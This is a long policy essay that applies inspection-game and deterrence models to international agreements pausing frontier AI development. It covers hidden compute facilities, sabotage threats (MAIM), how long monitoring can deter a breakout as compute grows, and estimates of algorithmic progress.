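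Sources disagree about whether declared facilities could be verified today. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspections of whole laboratories already make an international slowdown technically possible. Baker and colleagues' doubts about today's monitoring devices suggest otherwise. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, also concludes in a December overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that the tools aren't ready, and expects that a treaty signed now to pause training would probably have to shut data centres down.

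These positions are closer than they seem. Inspectors with unrestricted access to sites and records have less need for sophisticated instruments, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise says that more access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors still lack a way to verify declared facilities that reveals little and lets the facilities keep running.

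### Which lie is harder to catch?

A hidden facility looks harder to detect than a lie about a declared site, at least once the checks on declared sites work. At a declared site, inspectors have a list of chips and a log of jobs. They choose which entries to examine and can be more certain by examining more of them. Doubling the checks from 300 to 600 cuts the chance of missing a lie affecting 1% of entries from 5% to 0.2%. Inspectors looking for hidden facilities have no complete list to sample from, and if some programmes escape every method, more searching of the same kind soon stops helping.

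*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* discusses the working draft on low-trust verification. In that discussion, the draft's author agrees with a commenter that data centres unknown to the verifier would defeat the system, and calls this "a very important, upstream problem" that the draft leaves out.

Larger facilities are harder to hide. At several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, hiding one may be riskier than giving a false account of declared chips, especially while the verification instruments are unfinished. Satellites might miss a programme of 10,000 H100-equivalents, so at that size the hidden facility is probably already the weaker point in verification.

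Once hiding a site is less likely to be detected than lying about a declared one, money would be better spent on chip tracking, rewards for informants and the right to inspect undeclared sites than on better monitors at declared sites. However, Koopmanschap and Barten caution that research shouldn't necessarily concentrate on finding hidden facilities, because progress there may be harder.

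## How much cost, detection and punishment does deterrence need?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of finding a hidden programme (p), but we can work out how high it would have to be. A cheat gains G if its programme stays secret and loses L if others find it in time. It pays the concealment cost k either way. If compliance is worth 0, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p)G − pL − k

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which requires

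p ≥ (G − k) / (G + L)

The table shows the required p when G is 100.

| Concealment cost (k) | Loss if caught (L) | Required p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 60% |
| 40 | 50 | 40% |
| 10 | 200 | 30% |
| 10 | 0 | 90% |

The last row shows the case without punishment. A cheat then risks only what it spent on hiding, so others would have to catch it nine times out of ten to deter it. Iklé (1960) suggested in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains.

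An extra unit of k lowers the required p more than an extra unit of L does, because the cheat always bears k but suffers L only if caught. Starting from the first row, an extra unit of k lowers the required p by about 0.67 percentage points, and an extra unit of L lowers it by 0.4.

In practice, k is probably far below the values in the table. By the earlier budget, hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents for five years costs about $6 billion more than running them openly. Suppose a decisive lead in AI is worth $1 trillion, roughly a year of American military spending. If we scale that $1 trillion to G = 100, k is 0.6, which lowers the required p from 66.7% to 66.3% when L is 50. Even if secrecy made everything ten times as expensive, k would be only about 4 and the required p about 64%.

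Secrecy can matter more by slowing the programme down. Suppose the delay halves the cheat's potential gain, G, from 100 to 50. This loss is also a cost of concealment, but the cheat bears it only if the programme goes undetected, so it is simplest to subtract it from G. With k at 10 and L at 50, the required p is then 40%, the same as if G had stayed at 100 and k had risen to 40.

Deterrence can also work when the chance of detection is low, but the risk is then serious if a state cheats anyway. In an example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a state from attempting a breakout, although an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time.

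### When hiding buys safety

So far k and p have been independent, but a state spends money on hiding to lower p. Suppose others would find an unconcealed programme 80% of the time, G is 100 and L is 50. The table compares a world where every 10 units spent on hiding halve the chance of detection with one where halving it takes 50 units.

| Spent on hiding | p, if 10 units halve it | Cheat's average payoff | p, if 50 units halve it | Cheat's average payoff |
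|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −20 | 80% | −20 |
| 10 | 40% | 30 | 70% | −14 |
| 20 | 20% | 50 | 61% | −11 |
| 30 | 10% | 55 | 53% | −9 |
| 40 | 5% | 53 | 46% | −9 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 46 | 40% | −10 |

In the first world the cheat spends about 30, which lowers the actual chance of detection, p, to 10%. With k at 30, deterrence requires a p of 47%, so the programme is well worth having despite its cost. An analyst who saw only the spending might be wrongly reassured, because a higher k lowers the required p.

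In the second world, the state complies and spends nothing on hiding, because no amount of spending would make cheating worthwhile. The high cost of each reduction in risk deters it. A large concealment budget is therefore a bad sign if the state chose it freely, because the state would only have spent the money if it expected to gain overall.

Unavoidable costs, such as a smuggler's mark-up on chips, reduce a cheat's profit without helping it hide. In the first world, an unavoidable cost of more than 55 would wipe out that profit. Verifiers who want to make hiding expensive should therefore check whether the extra spending also makes the programme harder to detect. Forcing a state to split its cluster into small sites raises its costs and slows its training, but it also makes each site too small for satellites to recognise.

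### The inspector also has a choice

Inspections cost money and disrupt honest work, so a rival won't keep inspecting if it expects to find nothing. Dresher studied this problem in a 1962 RAND paper on arms control, and Maschler extended it in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes and generalises both models.

A single round is enough to show the main result. Suppose an inspection costs the rival 8 and always finds any programme that exists. The rival loses 100 if a breach goes undetected and 20 if an inspection catches it. For the state, G is 100, L is 50 and k is 10. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

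| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Rival inspects | Rival −8, state 0 | Rival −28, state −60 |
| Rival doesn't inspect | Rival 0, state 0 | Rival −100, state 90 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the rival always inspects, the state complies, so the rival has no reason to keep inspecting. Once it stops, the state cheats, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, where each side chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other with no better option.

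The rival has to inspect just often enough that cheating and complying are worth the same to the state. That rate is (G − k)/(G + L), or 60%, the same expression as in the deterrence condition. An inspection costs the rival 8 and saves it 80 if it catches a breach, so the state has to cheat 8/80 = 10% of the time for inspections to just cover their cost.

This 10% doesn't depend on k or L. If hiding becomes more expensive or punishment harsher, the rival inspects less and the state cheats as often as before.

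| k | L | Rival inspects | State cheats | Undetected breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 60% | 10% | 4% |
| 40 | 50 | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 200 | 30% | 10% | 7% |

Undetected breaches become more common, because the state cheats at the same rate and faces fewer inspections.

*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) made this result well known with the example of speeding drivers and police. Tsebelis called the usual view the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats a thinking opponent like the weather, which doesn't react to what people do. Police who expect drivers to obey the law monitor them less. Rewards for good behaviour fail in the same way as penalties. Tsebelis concluded that reducing violations requires changing the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring. In the inspection example, halving the cost of an inspection to 4 would halve the rate of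 cheating to 5%.

There is little evidence for this outside the model. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the American National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding fits his theorem, but poor data could also explain it. Most statistical studies of crime find that harsher punishment deters crime somewhat, though less than making punishment more likely does.

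The result also holds only if the state would cheat without inspections. If k exceeds G, hiding costs the state more than it could gain by cheating, so it complies even without inspections. Otherwise, the one-round game may be too simple. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco objects that the players should meet repeatedly. Two governments under a treaty certainly would. But as with cheap talk, the prospect of later dealings does little to restrain a state that expects a breakout to settle the contest.

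Real inspections also sometimes miss a secret programme. If each one finds a programme only 75% of the time, the rival in the original example has to inspect 80% of the time to reach the required 60% chance of detection. The state then cheats about 13% of the time, because each inspection is less valuable to the rival. If inspections succeed only half the time, even constant inspection gives just a 50% chance of detection, so the state always cheats.

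*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) studies such cases for agreements that no third party enforces. One of its paradoxes is that states will use verification technology less often as it gets better. In this game, when the chance that an inspection detects cheating rises from 75% to 100%, the rival inspects 60% of the time instead of 80%. The state also cheats less, which harsher punishment doesn't achieve.

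### Committing to inspect

The rival can avoid the paradox by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. If it commits to a rate slightly above 60%, the state's best response is always to comply. Von Stengel proves that an inspector who can commit in this way does better than one who cannot. In the example, the rival's average loss falls from 10 to about 4.8. The remaining loss is the cost of the inspections, which find no violations because the state complies.

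With a committed inspector, higher costs and penalties become useful again. If k is 40, an inspection rate just above 40% is enough, and inspections cost the rival about 3.2 on average. If L is 200, a rate just above 30% is enough, and the average cost is about 2.4. The state complies in both cases, and an honest state faces fewer inspections.

Tsebelis considered police who deliberately choose how often to enforce the law, while drivers react to that choice. He argued that if the police enforced it more often than the equilibrium rate, drivers would obey and the police would then want to cut back. The police are committed to the higher rate only if they cannot cut back. Likewise, a government that has seen ten years of clean inspections will face pressure to spend the inspection money elsewhere.

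An agreement could remove some of the inspector's discretion. Maschler's inspector decides whether to inspect by using a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify. An independent inspectorate with its own budget would serve the same purpose. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) applies this kind of commitment, called inspector leadership, to inspections in general, including cases where the inspected party can manipulate the data it reports. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, inspector leadership still produces legal behaviour when false alarms are possible.

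A fixed quota of visits is a poor form of commitment, because a cheat can count them. In Dresher's game the inspector spreads m inspections over n periods, and the inspected side may commit one breach. An inspection catches the breach only if both happen in the same period. If being caught costs as much as success gains, the cheat's average gain, as a share of the prize, is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

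where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. Applied to the twelve months of a year, the formula gives 55% of the prize with three inspections and 10% with seven, the numbers at issue in the 1963 test-ban talks. Those visits were to follow suspicious tremors, so the comparison is only illustrative, but it suggests that the difference between three and seven was worth arguing over.

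The gain from cheating never quite reaches zero when there are fewer inspections than months, because the state can wait until the inspectors have used up their visits. Von Stengel finds that even with a committed inspector, the state complies only while some inspections remain. He suggests that a treaty could instead fix the overall frequency of inspections and let a public random device choose the dates.

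Inspectors must commit to a search to find a hidden facility. Suppose a single facility is certain to be among the 3,700 American buildings that power records might flag. Inspectors would need to visit 2,220 of them at random to have a 60% chance of finding it. If harsher punishment lowered the detection probability needed for deterrence to 30%, they would need to visit only 1,110.

### After detection, what?

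The analysis so far takes L as given, but someone has to impose it. Iklé raised this problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", and Roberts (2001) returned to it in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. The question remains open for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their study of verification stops at detection and does not specify what response would deter. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) identifies a related gap in American strategy, which lacks credible commitments to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure.

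Iklé distinguished military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. Restoration alone may not punish a state that cheats. If detection returns the state to an open race, it loses only as much as it valued the agreement over racing. A state that would have preferred to race all along loses nothing and may even gain. If being caught leaves it 20 better off than complying, its loss L is −20, and with k at 10 the required detection probability p is 90/80. That is more than 100%, so even certain detection would not deter it.

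A threat to resume racing is credible in one respect, since a betrayed state has little reason to keep restraining itself. But racing also brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain) against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. If leaders believe that anyone who builds superintelligence will lose control of it, threatening to race means threatening to harm themselves as well as the cheat.

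Sanctions can go beyond restoration, but they would have to be enormous. On the scale where G is $1 trillion, an L of 50 means a loss of $500 billion. Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, so a cheat may doubt that those states will act. If it sees only a one-in-four chance of a punishment worth 200, the effective L is 50 and the required p rises from 30% back to 60%. It might be better to give states something to lose. If an agreement gave every member benefits worth 20, such as access to advanced chips for permitted uses, and a detected cheat forfeited them, L would rise from 50 to 70 and the required p would fall from 60% to 53%. Withdrawing a benefit also costs the other members less than starting a trade war, so the threat is easier to believe.

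Doubtful evidence weakens any threat of punishment. O'Neill, in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that when verification is good enough to deter cheating, an alarm is more likely to be false. Suppose a poor system catches 90% of breaches, raises false alarms in 5% of honest cases and leaves a 10% chance that a state is cheating. An alarm then has a 67% chance of being a real breach. A better system catches 95%, raises false alarms in 3% of honest cases and deters so well that the chance of cheating is only 1%. Its alarms have a 24% chance of being real. The better system deters more cheating, but its alarms give a government a weaker case for punishing anyone.

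If governments punish on such evidence anyway, compliance becomes less attractive. When an honest state has a probability f of wrongful punishment, the condition becomes

p ≥ (G − k + fL) / (G + L)

With k at 10, L at 200 and f at 10%, the required p rises from 30% to 37%. Severe penalties therefore require stronger evidence. A rival that has only a suspicion is better off demanding access first, because that does little harm to an honest state.

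### Sabotage as the penalty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a more direct response, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They would start with covert sabotage and escalate to overt cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

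The name MAIM recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on prevention. Any punishment has to come before the breakout because, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state that won the race to highly capable AI would dominate its rivals so completely that no second strike would be credible.

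Sabotage may not be much of a punishment, however. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes an objection from RAND researchers that a state loses essentially the same thing whether it halts its programme or rivals destroy it. L is then close to zero and the required p is 90%, where p is now the chance that rivals both find the programme and stop it. If sabotage stopped only half of the programmes it hit, p could not exceed 50% even with perfect detection.

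MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that sabotage would stop a programme. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and chips spread across many sites are hard to destroy at once. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed but never halted them. To deter a determined state, a rival might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

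Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races regardless, because such a state has to spend heavily on protecting its projects, which leaves less for research, and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also argue that the largest data centres use too much power and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. In the deterrence condition, they expect the threat to raise k and lower G. If it raised k to 40 and lowered G to 60, the required p would fall to 33% even with L at zero. However, the protection would presumably also make sabotage less likely to succeed, which could weaken deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

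The most serious objection is that rivals may not know when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability requires each side to see enough of the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals won't see enough. Compute is a poor guide to progress when algorithms keep improving, and progress may be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or spread across many laboratories. Close spying can also provoke a crisis, especially since spies who monitor a rival's research can steal it too.

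False alarms and missed detections would both be dangerous. In one of the essay's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a superintelligence project, when China is only building a national cloud service. In another, American agencies miss a powerful new type of model and respond too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but argue that the race itself creates this risk, with or without MAIM. They expect fully autonomous AI research to take months or years to reach superintelligence, giving rivals time to act. They also want states to agree on inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could give a state the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

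A compute agreement would remove part of the circularity. States would agree to inspections, and inspectors would look for undeclared chips, which are much easier to recognise than progress towards superintelligence. MIRI likewise recommends drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals would still have to find any undeclared site, but they would sabotage it only as a last resort, if its government refused to admit inspectors.

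*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making a country's AI sector more resilient so that it can ride out a conflict. If resilience also meant that a rival's secret lead was no longer decisive, it would reduce G without requiring punishment. With k at 10 and L at 50, lowering G from 100 to 60 reduces the required p from 60% to 45%.

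### Who still cheats when the price goes up?

A verifier doesn't know how much a state would gain by cheating. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) analyses treaties in which the evidence is noisy and the inspected side's payoffs are uncertain. One earlier approach was to maximise "excess deterrence", presumably so that a state with more to gain than expected would still comply.

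Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70% chance that a government is content and would gain only 20 from cheating, a 20% chance that it is tempted and would gain 80, and a 10% chance that it is determined and would gain 400. Let the chance of detection, p, be 40% and the punishment, L, be 50. If the cost of cheating, k, is 10, both the tempted and the determined governments cheat, so the chance of a hidden programme is 30%. If k rises to 40, only the determined government cheats, and the chance falls to 10%.

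Although the chance of cheating has fallen by two-thirds, the expected harm to the rival before any detection falls by only 29%, from 56 to 40, if that harm is proportional to the cheat's gain. To deter the determined government as well, p would have to be 80%, or 60% if L were 200.

Governments with more to gain from cheating are also likely to be harder to catch. In the earlier example, where every 10 units of spending on hiding halve the chance of detection, a government with 80 units to gain spends a little under 30 on hiding and faces an 11% chance of detection. One with 400 to gain spends about 46 and faces a 3% chance. Once higher costs have deterred the governments with less to gain, a larger share of the remaining programmes will evade every search. A clean inspection record is then weaker evidence of compliance than it would be if all cheats were equally careful.

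How determined a government is to cheat depends partly on what it believes about its rival. If it expects the rival to break out first, it will think that complying leaves it defenceless, and so see a larger gain from cheating (G). If better verification convinces it that the rival is complying, G falls, and it may no longer want to cheat, even if no realistic punishment could have deterred it before.

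## How long does deterrence last as computing power grows?

Inspections that deter cheating at the start of an agreement may no longer deter it two years later, even if nobody breaks the rules. If chip factories keep running during a pause in AI development, both sides own more compute every month, and a secret programme that starts later can advance faster. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, works out how long deterrence would last under such a pause. Gan offers this calculation as a test for agreements like AI 2040's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

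### Four payoffs

In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower each choose whether to pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one advances while the other pauses. The chance of an AI catastrophe, which would wipe out both values, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

| What happens | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
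|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing yields 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other advances. If both advance for this reason, each gets 1.0, when both could have had 2.5 by holding back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

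### Enough monitoring to deter, but not too much to pay for

Gan measures monitoring as a rate, m, the average number of findings per month that it would produce while a secret programme is running. If the response window is w months, the chance of a finding in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

After a timely finding, the rival restarts its own programme and both countries get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would leave the rival with only 0.6. A cheat therefore gets 3.2 if nobody finds its programme in time and 1.0 if somebody does. Compliance is at least as good as this gamble if

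mw ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

If the window is 12 months, m must be about 0.032 per month, or one finding every 31 months on average. The chance of detection within the window is then 32%, which matches the static deterrence condition for a gain of 0.7, a loss of 1.5 and no concealment cost.

At that rate, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut the success rate to 10%, monitoring would have to produce about 0.19 findings per month, six times as many.

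Neither country would accept that much monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings per month, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so they will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. The monitoring needed for deterrence reaches this limit when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, deterring a breakout would take more monitoring than either country would accept, so no agreement is possible.

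### Why the window shrinks

The response window starts at 12 months although the follower is only six months behind. Gan assumes that the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, meaning that it learns from the leader's work. At first 81% of its progress comes from diffusion. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn as it closes the gap, so it slows down. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the catch-up time is

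ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With u at 3.9 and δ at 13.2%, it is 12 months.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause. In this model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later begins from the same capability but closes the gap faster.

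| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The window reaches its critical length in month 18.9. Until then, the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same, so an observer who compared only those models would notice no change.

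Gan's example assumes a 36-month pause. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold to month 31.8, after which the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the critical window would be 13.8 months and the two countries would never reach an agreement. Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader responds slowly. It holds only to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

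The parties can also make the agreement worth more by both committing to the same safety research during the pause and letting inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by about a third, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out becomes less tempting, both countries will pay for more monitoring, and the agreement holds until month 25.5.

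### Rivals of similar strength

Two countries with similar resources have less time to catch each other cheating. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and its research speeds up as compute grows. If diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the follower catches up in 7.6 months and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. A follower that still starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for.

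If the two also have equally capable models, a cheat is ahead from the first day. The question is then how long a lead it needs before the lead becomes decisive. Call this Δ, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. The response window d months into the pause is

(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. If six months' progress is decisive, no agreement is possible. If it takes 12, the agreement lasts to month 12.4, and if it takes 18, to month 22.8.

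*Plan A* would make the United States and China more alike. Forethought objects that it would let China nearly catch up in compute, and also in software because all algorithms would become public. On Gan's account, this would also make the agreement harder to keep.

But *Plan A* assumes much slower growth in compute during the pause than Gan, who assumes fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI found that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, and the figures that Forethought quotes for *Plan A* imply growth of only 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040. Gan doesn't calculate dates for these slower rates, but the formula for equal rivals gives them. With Δ at 12 and everything else unchanged, Epoch AI's rate moves the last possible date from month 12.4 to about month 17. The rates in *Plan A* move it to between month 22 and month 60, so at the slowest rate deterrence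 could last for nearly all of the planned five years.

### How much weight can month 18.9 bear?

Gan presents the date as a result of chosen inputs, not as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the critical window would rise to 8.9 months, and the date, read off Gan's catch-up times, would be about month 11.

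The game also covers only one round of decisions. Once a country starts a secret programme in this model, it can't stop, and the rival can't punish it later in any other way. Countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it, which would strengthen deterrence.

The model assumes that every finding is true. If there were instead a 10% chance of a false finding setting off a race between two honest countries, the value of cooperation would fall from 2.5 to 2.35. By a rough extension of Gan's method, the critical window would then be 9.8 months and the agreement would last only to about month 8. The calculation is crude, because a government that received a doubtful finding would presumably investigate before restarting anything, but it suggests that the accuracy of findings could matter as much as their cost.

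The assumption that a breakout is decisive matters even more. In the main example, the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses the longer race to a leader that waits the full 36 months. The leader then restarts and, in month 39.6, is first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because at equal capability its research runs more than seven times as fast as the follower's. If only the end of that race counted, the breakout wouldn't be decisive. The clock therefore applies where a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because a state could use it for a crippling cyberattack.

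Gan keeps the leader's window for a secret advance at 12 months, even though the leader's compute also grows. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, and the leader's window shrinks in the same way, the agreement ends in month 12.4.

The risks in the payoff table are also much lower than those in the scenario behind the model, where cooperation through a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% risk of catastrophe and an immediate race carries an 80% risk. With Gan's other numbers, a race that dangerous would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. A country would do better by waiting while its rival broke out, unless catastrophe were certain. The leader therefore wouldn't restart after finding a secret programme, so no amount of monitoring would deter one.

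Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Gan finds that, at the original monitoring cost, cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. The two countries would have to get through the first six months without effective deterrence.

A lower risk doesn't make the agreement last longer either. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a race between the two countries carries a 28% risk. The threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but avoiding the race is worth less, so the countries will pay for less monitoring. The agreement is possible only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Of the risk levels Gan tries, the illustrative one that gives month 18.9 is therefore unusually favourable to an agreement.

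### Adding a price for hiding

In Gan's model, developing AI costs a country 0.8 whether it does so openly or in secret, so hiding adds no cost. The following extension, which is not Gan's and uses numbers that are not Gan's, adds a concealment cost.

Suppose a cheat pays k on top of its other costs, whether or not anyone finds the programme. With T for the payoff from an unanswered breakout, C for cooperation and R for a race, the cheat's gamble is now worth

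e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R − k

This is no better than compliance if

mw ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R + k)]

The most that honest countries will pay for monitoring stays the same, because they have nothing to hide.

| Concealment cost (k) | Chance of timely detection needed | Critical window (months) | Agreement holds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| 0.03 | 30% | 6.54 | About month 20.5 |
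| 0.3 | 18% | 3.61 | Month 31.8, where the game's range ends |
| 0.7 | 0% | None | No monitoring needed |

At k = 0.7, the cost of hiding a programme equals what a state would gain from a successful breakout compared with complying, so it gains nothing by cheating, even without monitoring. At k = 0.3, the agreement lasts as long as it would if monitoring cost half as much. But the chance of detection needed to deter cheating also falls to 18%, so a state that cheated anyway would have an 82% chance of success.

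In dollars, these costs are far above anything in the earlier budget. If the gain of 0.7 corresponds to $1 trillion, as in the previous section, then a cost of 0.3 is about $430 billion. Hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents for five years costs about $6 billion, or 0.004 on this scale, and would make the agreement last about a week longer. If a secret programme cost ten times as much as the $4.8 billion open one, the extra cost would be about $43 billion, which corresponds to the row for 0.03 and adds less than two months.

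Secrecy helps deterrence more when it slows the programme, because that leaves more time to respond. Gan calculates that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion, for example through better protection against theft, raises it to 14.9 months.

A hidden facility would suffer a much larger cut. Gan's follower cheats with the full research capacity of its normal programme. If it could use only 1% of that compute, its own research would run at a tenth of the speed, and the simplified formula gives a catch-up time of about 28 months. Even this assumes that the hidden project learns from the leader as fast as before, although it would need compute to apply what it learned.

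How long deterrence lasts also depends on whether a cheating state can use the new chips. If inspectors track every new chip, a hidden stock from before the agreement doesn't grow, so Gan's time limit on deterrence doesn't apply to a programme that depends on that stock. The limit still applies to a state that secretly redirects its declared chips, or that expels the inspectors and uses those chips openly. Growth in compute therefore weakens deterrence mainly at declared sites. Hidden sites become more dangerous for a different reason.

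### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

Better software makes a programme of a given size more dangerous without more chips. The estimates mentioned at the start, of threefold and sixtyfold annual falls in required compute, cover different periods and use different methods.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three older estimates, from Epoch AI, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and a group of academic researchers. Under these estimates, the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, which means it falls by a factor of three to four each year.

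MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models released from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls. The estimate is 60-fold or 16-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Its author expects the overall rate to be about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter argued that the method is unreliable because the rates for individual levels of capability ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The commenter also suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had driven the result, but withdrew that objection after the author removed both and still got 44-fold and 16-fold.

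In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Public data on training compute are scarce, and developers can tune models to do well on the benchmarks researchers use to compare them.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|
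| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

If the compute needed for the same result fell a hundredfold, a programme that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would be difficult to hide, would need only 1,000, which fit in a building that looks ordinary from the air. A training run that takes two years on 16 unmonitored H100s would take about a week.

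The high estimates measure catching up to the frontier, which is easier than advancing it because a developer can learn from the outputs of existing models. This is often the relevant case for a cheat under a pause, who may only want to match the frozen frontier. A cheat who wants to go beyond it will probably progress more slowly, with no more advanced models to learn from.

An agreement could also slow the trend by restricting research. If it lets the legal frontier keep advancing, a hidden programme needs more compute to keep up, even as each fixed capability gets cheaper to reach. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Under a pause, the legal frontier stops advancing, so a hidden programme no longer needs increasing amounts of compute to match it.

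Better algorithms may help small programmes less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the biggest improvements save more compute in larger training runs. An earlier estimate put the gain from a decade of algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold, but for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP it may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

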